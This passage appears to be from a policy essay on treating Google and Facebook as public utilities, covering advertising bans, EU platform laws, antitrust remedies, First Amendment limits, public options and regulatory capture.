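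The ban would also affect the two companies differently. When somebody types "emergency plumber" into Google, Google can sell an advertisement against those words without knowing anything else about her. Facebook usually has no query to match advertisements to. A ban that allowed advertising matched to searches might cost Facebook a great deal and leave much of Google's search business intact, even though Google Search has the stronger claim to be infrastructure.

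### Meta's subscription in Europe

Something related has been tried in Europe, where Meta began in November 2023 to offer users a choice between agreeing to personalised advertising and paying for Facebook and Instagram without advertisements. The subscription cost €9.99 a month on the web and €12.99 on phones. Even the web price came to about €120 a year, roughly five times what Rahman and Teachout had estimated. Such subscriptions are expensive partly because the people most willing to pay are often the ones advertisers most want to reach.

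In April 2025 the European Commission fined Meta €200 million under the Digital Markets Act, a European law on large platforms. If users refuse to let a company combine their personal data, the Act requires it to offer them an equivalent service that uses less of it. The Commission decided that Meta had not done this by letting users choose between paying and consenting. By then Meta had lowered the price and, in November 2024, added a free version with less personalised advertisements. Users could not skip some of these for several seconds, so Meta partly made up for using less personal data by taking more of users' attention. In January 2026 Meta said that it had "aligned with the European Commission on further changes" to this version.

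The dispute shows that when a company charges extra for privacy, people with less money have more reason to accept surveillance. It does not test Rahman's ban, because Meta could still track everyone who agreed. A ban would protect everybody equally, but it would also take away the free, personalised service that many people seem happy to use. The Commission's approach avoids pricing people out of privacy by keeping a free service that uses less data.

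So far it has not visibly hurt Meta. According to Market Inference (2026), Meta's revenue from users in Europe rose 24% in 2025, slightly faster than in the United States and Canada. This is weak evidence about the effects of a full ban, because Meta could still show fully personalised advertisements to Europeans who accepted them.

### Limiting the data directly

Rahman offers other ways to restrict what platforms can do with data. He argues that privacy law usually focuses too much on the individual whose information a firm collects. If the law instead barred firms from collecting certain kinds of data, it would limit their power over everybody, including people who would have clicked "agree". He also mentions software designed to feed platforms false data about its users.

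This seems to conflict with the 2020 paper, in which he and Teachout say that consent and privacy do not adequately address the companies' incentives. The positions are compatible if the later criticism is mainly of privacy rules that users can waive. A flat ban on collecting health data, for example, would work like a narrower version of the advertising ban.

His other suggestion is a "big data tax". It would discourage firms from collecting information of little value to them, much as a tax on financial transactions discourages short-term speculation by making each trade more expensive. Choosing what to tax is difficult, because an hour of holiday video takes up far more storage than a note that someone is pregnant, but the note is far more sensitive. A tax on new collection would also put newcomers at a disadvantage to Google and Facebook, which already have years of records. Even so,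 the tax has an advantage over California's proposed "data dividend", which would pay people for their data. Rahman and Teachout cite the concern that such payments would not remove the incentive to invade privacy.

### Governing the ranking itself

All of these measures leave someone in charge of the ranking. A Google without targeted advertising would still have to put one plumber above another, and its gatekeeping power would remain. Simons and Ghosh start from this problem. They treat the ranking algorithms themselves as infrastructure and argue that designing them is unavoidably political, because any design favours some groups and values over others. (Simons disclosed that he was a visiting researcher at Facebook when they wrote the paper.)

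Simons and Ghosh would require Google and Facebook to build public values such as equal access and non-discrimination into these systems. Their main example is a model that predicts whether a user will click on an advertisement. If women have tended to click on advertisements for lower-paid jobs, the model will show women more of those jobs, which will reinforce the pattern. Rahman and Teachout's ban would end this use of personal data, whereas Simons and Ghosh would keep the model but make the companies correct it, even if that made it less accurate. They would also make the companies explain to citizens how they design their most important algorithms, but would not require them to publish the code.

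Simons and Ghosh's proposal is largely managerial by Rahman's standards. Facebook combines the predictions of hundreds of models to order a single feed, and regulators would have to judge the effects of those models as the company kept revising them. Simons and Ghosh would give companies considerable discretion over how to comply, which makes the rules more flexible but adds to the advantage companies have from knowing their systems better than any regulator does. They also want ordinary citizens to have a say in how the algorithms work. That answers Rahman's complaint about unaccountable power more directly than an advertising ban does, because a company funded by fees can still decide alone who gets seen.

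## What would treating platforms as utilities require, and is it lawful?

Rahman would regulate platforms with firewalls, public obligations and public options. A firewall separates an essential service from other business that could corrupt it. A public obligation is a duty such as equal treatment, and a public option is a publicly run alternative that competes with private providers. Rahman applied all three to large technology firms in *Written testimony of K. Sabeel Rahman* (2020), which he gave to a House antitrust subcommittee.

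### Firewalls and break-ups

Suppose Google ran its own service for booking plumbers. It would have a reason to rank that service above an independent plumber's page, and the plumber would struggle to prove that it had done so. A firewall would remove that incentive by barring Google from owning the booking service. Rahman and Teachout mention Google Shopping and Google Maps as businesses that Google might have to give up.

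Lina Khan's *The Separation of Platforms and Commerce* (2019) collects American precedents from railroads, banking, television and telephones. In 1906, for example, Congress barred railroads from carrying most goods they had produced themselves. Railroads that owned coal mines had been able to deny independent mines the wagons they needed.

The usual objection is that combined services are often better. Someone who searches for an emergency plumber probably wants a map. In 2024, when the European Union's Digital Markets Act began to restrict how Google favours its own services, Google removed links to Google Maps from its European search results. This helped rival map services but annoyed people who liked the links.

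Rahman replies that critics have exaggerated the costs of break-ups, and that the break-up of AT&T helped make today's technology companies possible. AT&T is a good precedent for the benefits, but the boundary between local and long-distance telephone service was fairly clear, and it is harder to say whether a map is part of a search engine or a separate business. Even with AT&T, a federal judge spent more than a decade deciding which businesses the local companies could enter. A firewall may also need a lot of supervision if its boundary is unclear.

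The closest recent test is the federal case against Google Search. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly, partly by paying Apple and others to make it the default search engine. The Justice Department asked him to make Google sell its Chrome browser. He refused in September 2025, because Google had not used Chrome to impose the illegal restrictions. He banned exclusive deals and ordered Google to share some of its search data with qualified competitors, but he let it keep paying for default placement.

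Both sides have appealed. The government wants the appeals court to uphold the monopoly finding but stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). Google wants the finding overturned, arguing that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws" (MediaPost, *Google Pushes Court To Reverse Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026). They jointly asked for a hearing as soon as December 9, 2026 (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*).

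Google and the government are still arguing in the trial court about what the order means. Google complains that the government's proposed measures go beyond the order, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*. Rahman prefers structural rules partly to avoid such arguments.

A second judge, Leonie Brinkema, refused in September 2026 to break up Google's advertising technology business, which she had found to be partly an illegal monopoly. She called a sale "neither realistic nor needed", according to TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law*, and ordered Google to make its tools work with competitors' products and give publishers more data about its auctions. She also worried that AI might disrupt the industry before a long break-up was finished. With the FTC's loss to Meta, the government is now "0-3" in its attempts to break up large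 technology companies, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*.

These defeats make it less likely that judges will impose Rahman's firewalls, but they matter less for his argument that Congress should. An antitrust judge has to fit the remedy to a violation, while Congress can separate two businesses without proving that anyone broke the law, as it did with the railroads. In 2021, a House committee approved a bill to do this to the largest platforms, but it never became law.

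Selling Chrome would not have put much of a firewall between Google's search engine and its other services. It might have helped other search engines reach people, but Google could still have ranked its own services above a plumber's page.

### What Europe requires

Public obligations would limit how Google and Facebook treat the people who depend on them, without breaking up the companies. Rahman suggests that platforms should have to treat businesses fairly, without skewing search results, and let users take their data elsewhere. He also suggests interoperability, which means making competing services work together. If Facebook had to be interoperable, the community theatre with 9,000 followers could move to another platform and still reach them.

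The European Union has gone furthest toward treating platforms as utilities. In *EU Big Tech Laws* (2026), Alexandre de Streel, a law professor at the University of Namur, asks whether the EU's two main platform laws amount to utility regulation. One of them, the Digital Markets Act, covers companies that are an important gateway between businesses and their customers, have a significant impact on the European market, and hold a lasting position. The law presumes that a service is such a gateway if it has more than 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU.

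These criteria come close to Rahman's, because they count businesses' dependence on a platform as well as users'. They also leave room for judgement. Microsoft's search engine, Bing, met the size thresholds but escaped the law because Microsoft showed that businesses did not need it to reach people. By de Streel's count, the European Commission had designated seven companies and 23 of their services.

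The Act has 22 obligations. Google may not favour its own services in its rankings, and it must share search and click data with other search engines. Messenger must work with competing messaging apps that request it. De Streel stresses that the law opens platforms up rather than breaking them up. The Commission can consider a break-up only if a company violates the Act at least three times in eight years.

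The Digital Services Act deals with content and its risks. The largest platforms must assess each year how their services might harm users, elections or fundamental rights, and reduce those risks. They must also offer a feed that does not rely on profiling the user. De Streel calls the Act "primarily a managerial solution", because it leaves personalised advertising mostly legal. It does ban ads targeted using sensitive data, such as religion, and ads targeted at children using profiling.

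De Streel concludes that the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act together may be an emerging form of utility regulation, though neither mentions public utilities. This is more convincing for the Digital Markets Act, which gives businesses rights of access. The Digital Services Act is closer to bank supervision, and de Streel expects that large technology companies may come to resemble banks in this respect.

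European enforcement has been slow. The Commission opened an investigation into Google's treatment of rival shopping services in 2010, ruled against it in 2017, and won the final appeal in 2024. The Digital Markets Act was meant to speed up enforcement, but in March 2025, a year after its obligations took effect, the Commission preliminarily found that Google Search still favoured Google's own services.

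### Can a ranking be neutral?

Christopher Yoo, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, doubts that common carriage suits the internet at all. He argues in *Common Carriage's Domain* (2018) that it works best under five conditions:

- The product is a commodity.
- It connects to other products in simple ways.
- The technology is uniform and stable.
- The network is fully built.
- Demand for each firm's product is fairly stable.

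Water, gas and electricity mostly meet these conditions. A regulator can compare two households' electricity bills because a kilowatt-hour is the same for both. Yoo thinks broadband fits the conditions poorly, and Google Search fits them worse. Two plumbers' web pages are not interchangeable, and people use Google because it ranks some pages above others.

Yoo also gives Rahman some support by pointing out that the law has often treated taxis, inns and trucks as common carriers even though they had no monopoly. Meta's victory over the FTC therefore wouldn't by itself exempt Facebook from common carriage rules. But courts have usually reserved common carriage for firms that offer to serve everyone on the same terms, and a search engine makes an individual decision about every page. De Streel notes that an Ohio court ruled in 2025, for roughly this reason, that Google Search is not a common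 carrier.

Equal treatment has to mean something narrower for a ranking. One possible rule would require Google to rank its own pages by the same formula as everyone else's. This is roughly the European rule, and it would protect the plumber from Google's hypothetical booking service. But Google could comply with a formula that rewards features only its own service has, so a regulator would have to examine the formula too.

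Another rule could forbid Google to demote pages for reasons unrelated to what searchers want. Google could not, for example, punish a plumber for refusing to buy advertisements. This is closer to the old rule against a railroad favouring one farmer over his neighbour. Somebody would still have to decide which reasons are unrelated. A third approach would give site owners notice of a serious demotion, an explanation and a way to appeal. That would limit Google's arbitrary power without telling it how to rank pages, though the explanations would also help spammers.

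Under any of these rules, Google could still choose whether to favour pages with video. If Google favoured them, recipe websites without video would lose visitors even though the same formula applied to everybody. Equal treatment can therefore stop Google from favouring particular websites, but it can't remove the power that comes from choosing the formula.

American regulators would probably need a new law before they could try to treat platforms as utilities. In January 2025 a federal appeals court struck down network neutrality rules for internet providers, which are much more like telephone companies than Google is. The court held that existing law did not allow the Federal Communications Commission to treat broadband as common carriage.

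### The First Amendment

A new law would also have to satisfy the First Amendment, which limits government interference with private companies' speech. Rahman and Teachout argue that their proposals would serve free speech, relying on two Supreme Court cases.

The first is *Associated Press v. United States* (1945). The Associated Press, a news agency owned jointly by newspapers, let its members keep local competitors out. The Court rejected its claim that the First Amendment protected it from antitrust law. The case is a good precedent for applying ordinary competition rules to companies that deal in speech, but the Court did not tell any newspaper what to print.

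Their second case, *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994), is closer to common carriage. It concerned a law that made cable companies carry local television stations. Rahman and Teachout say the Court upheld this requirement, but in 1994 the Court only chose the legal standard and sent the case back. It upheld the requirement in 1997, by five votes to four. The Court considered it important that a cable company controlled the wire into the home and could cut off a channel. This control resembles Rahman's transmission power. Google has no such wire, so a court might find its control over the plumber's access to customers less worrying.

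The Supreme Court considered feeds directly in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Texas and Florida laws restricting how large platforms could remove or demote users' posts. One appeals court had accepted Texas's comparison of platforms to common carriers, while another had rejected it in Florida's case. The Supreme Court set aside both decisions without relying on common carriage, because neither court had properly considered everything the laws covered. Blake Reid, in *Uncommon Carriage* (2024), doubts that common carriage is coherent enough to settle such questions.

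*First Amendment Governance* observes that the Court still gave some guidance. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that Facebook and YouTube engage in expression when they compile feeds by their own content standards, and that Texas could not override those choices merely to achieve a better balance of viewpoints. That reasoning is a serious problem for any rule that would make Facebook promote a tenants' union as much as the tenants' landlord.

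The opinion did not decide whether feeds that respond only to users' behaviour count as expression. Ranking posts by what each person is likely to click may not express much of a view. In September 2025 another appeals court allowed California to enforce most of a law restricting personalised feeds for children, and said that whether such a feed is expressive depends on the facts. Meta might therefore face an awkward choice between calling its ranking editorial judgement and calling it a neutral response to users.

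Search results have some protection too. In 2014 a federal trial court dismissed a lawsuit by democracy activists who said that the Chinese search engine Baidu had hidden their writings from Americans, holding that the First Amendment protected Baidu's choices. The alleged conduct is an example of the gatekeeping power Rahman fears, and the ruling shows how hard that power may be to regulate.

Firewalls look legally safest because they restrict what a company owns without regulating how it ranks content. Kagan's opinion mentions competition law as a way to protect access to many sources of information. In January 2025 the Court unanimously upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese parent to sell the app or lose access to the American market. That decision relied on national security concerns, so it would offer Congress only limited support for a law separating Google from Google Maps.

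Data portability rules should be fairly safe from legal challenge for similar reasons. A ban on Google favouring its own services is riskier because it affects the ranking, but the ban depends on who owns a page, not on the page's opinions. Rules about which lawful posts Facebook must show are the most vulnerable to challenge.

The advertising ban falls in between. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that stopped drug companies from using doctors' prescription records for marketing without the doctors' consent. Vermont let others use the same records for other purposes, so the Court treated the law as a burden on particular speakers and messages. A court could treat a ban that covered only advertising uses of personal data, and only on essential platforms, in much the same way.

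Rahman and Teachout could reply that their ban would allow every advertisement and restrict only how platforms choose the audience. That argument might succeed, but a general limit on collecting data would probably be legally safer. The Court suggested that Vermont would have had a stronger case if it had protected the records against nearly all uses.

### Public options

A public option avoids some of these problems because the government doesn't tell a private company what to say. Rahman hopes that a plain service with fair terms would also push private firms to improve theirs. His main digital example is municipal broadband, in which a city sells internet access. He is more tentative about platforms, noting only that others have proposed public alternatives.

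Municipal broadband has a mixed record. In Chattanooga, Tennessee, the city's electricity company offered gigabit speeds across its whole service area in 2010. Comcast had sued to stop the network and later offered faster connections there, which is the kind of pressure Rahman has in mind. Provo, Utah, struggled to make its network profitable and sold it to Google for one dollar in 2013, while residents kept paying off the debt.

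A public search engine would face stronger competition. In 2005 the French and German governments announced Quaero, a search project that President Jacques Chirac promoted as an answer to Google. Germany soon withdrew, and Quaero never attracted a large audience. The EU has since funded a more modest project, an open web index that others can use to build search engines.

A public index of the web seems a better idea, since crawling the web is expensive and competitors can share the cost. Each search engine could then rank the pages in its own way, so a plumber who did badly on one might do well on another. But an index does not include Google's records of what people click, so public options may work best alongside obligations to share data.

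The First Amendment would bind a social media platform run by the American government, so the platform could not remove most lawful abuse, and many people would avoid it. They might also distrust a government that held their private messages. Publicly funding an independent non-profit would reduce both problems. But the theatre's followers would still be on Facebook, and the theatre could reach them from the new service only if Facebook had to connect with it.

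Proposals to extend utility law to AI also include public options. Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman's *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024) examines the industry layer by layer, from chips and cloud computing to models and applications. Its proposals include separating some of these layers, requiring equal access, and offering public computing. For instance, a cloud company might have to serve its own AI developers and their competitors on the same terms. This duty would be easier to define than neutrality in search, because computing time is more like a commodity than search results are, although the technology is still changing.

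### Capture and accountability

All of these tools would give power to officials, and a long-standing objection is regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates. Technology companies' inside knowledge makes this more likely. According to de Streel, the Commission has more than 300 staff for both European laws, which together cover some of the largest companies in the world.

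Politicians can capture a regulator too. The FTC opened an inquiry into "tech censorship" in February 2025, after Republicans had complained for years that platforms suppressed conservative views. An agency with authority over rankings could push for the changes its political allies wanted. This risk is a good reason to prefer rules that leave officials little discretion, and it is a stronger objection to supervising the News Feed than to separating Google from Google Shopping.

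Yoo and Giovanna Massarotto share Thierer's worry about entrenchment. De Streel reports their argument that treating monopoly as inevitable can make it so. Rahman is vulnerable to this criticism because his definition of infrastructure assumes that some concentration is useful, and he and Teachout would keep some of it even after a break-up.

The best reply is de Streel's distinction between two kinds of utility regulation. The older kind accepted a monopoly and controlled its prices, while the newer kind helps competitors enter. A regulated fee for Facebook would belong to the older kind and could entrench the company for decades. Interoperability belongs to the newer kind because it would let people leave Facebook without losing touch with those who stayed.

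Rahman wants regulatory oversight to be more "democratically-accountable". He has suggested agencies with experts in data, law, ethics and sociology, but expertise alone would not give the public much control. An agency could also reserve seats for small businesses and ordinary users, or be required to answer their complaints in public, though well-funded groups would still find it easier to attend every meeting.

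James Muldoon, a political theorist, would go further. In *Platform Socialism* (2022) he argues for platforms that users, workers and communities own and govern themselves. On that view, a utility commission still leaves control with the people at the top. Rahman's approach is easier to achieve because it can begin with companies that billions of people already use, but most of those people could only petition a regulator and would have no vote on how the feed works.
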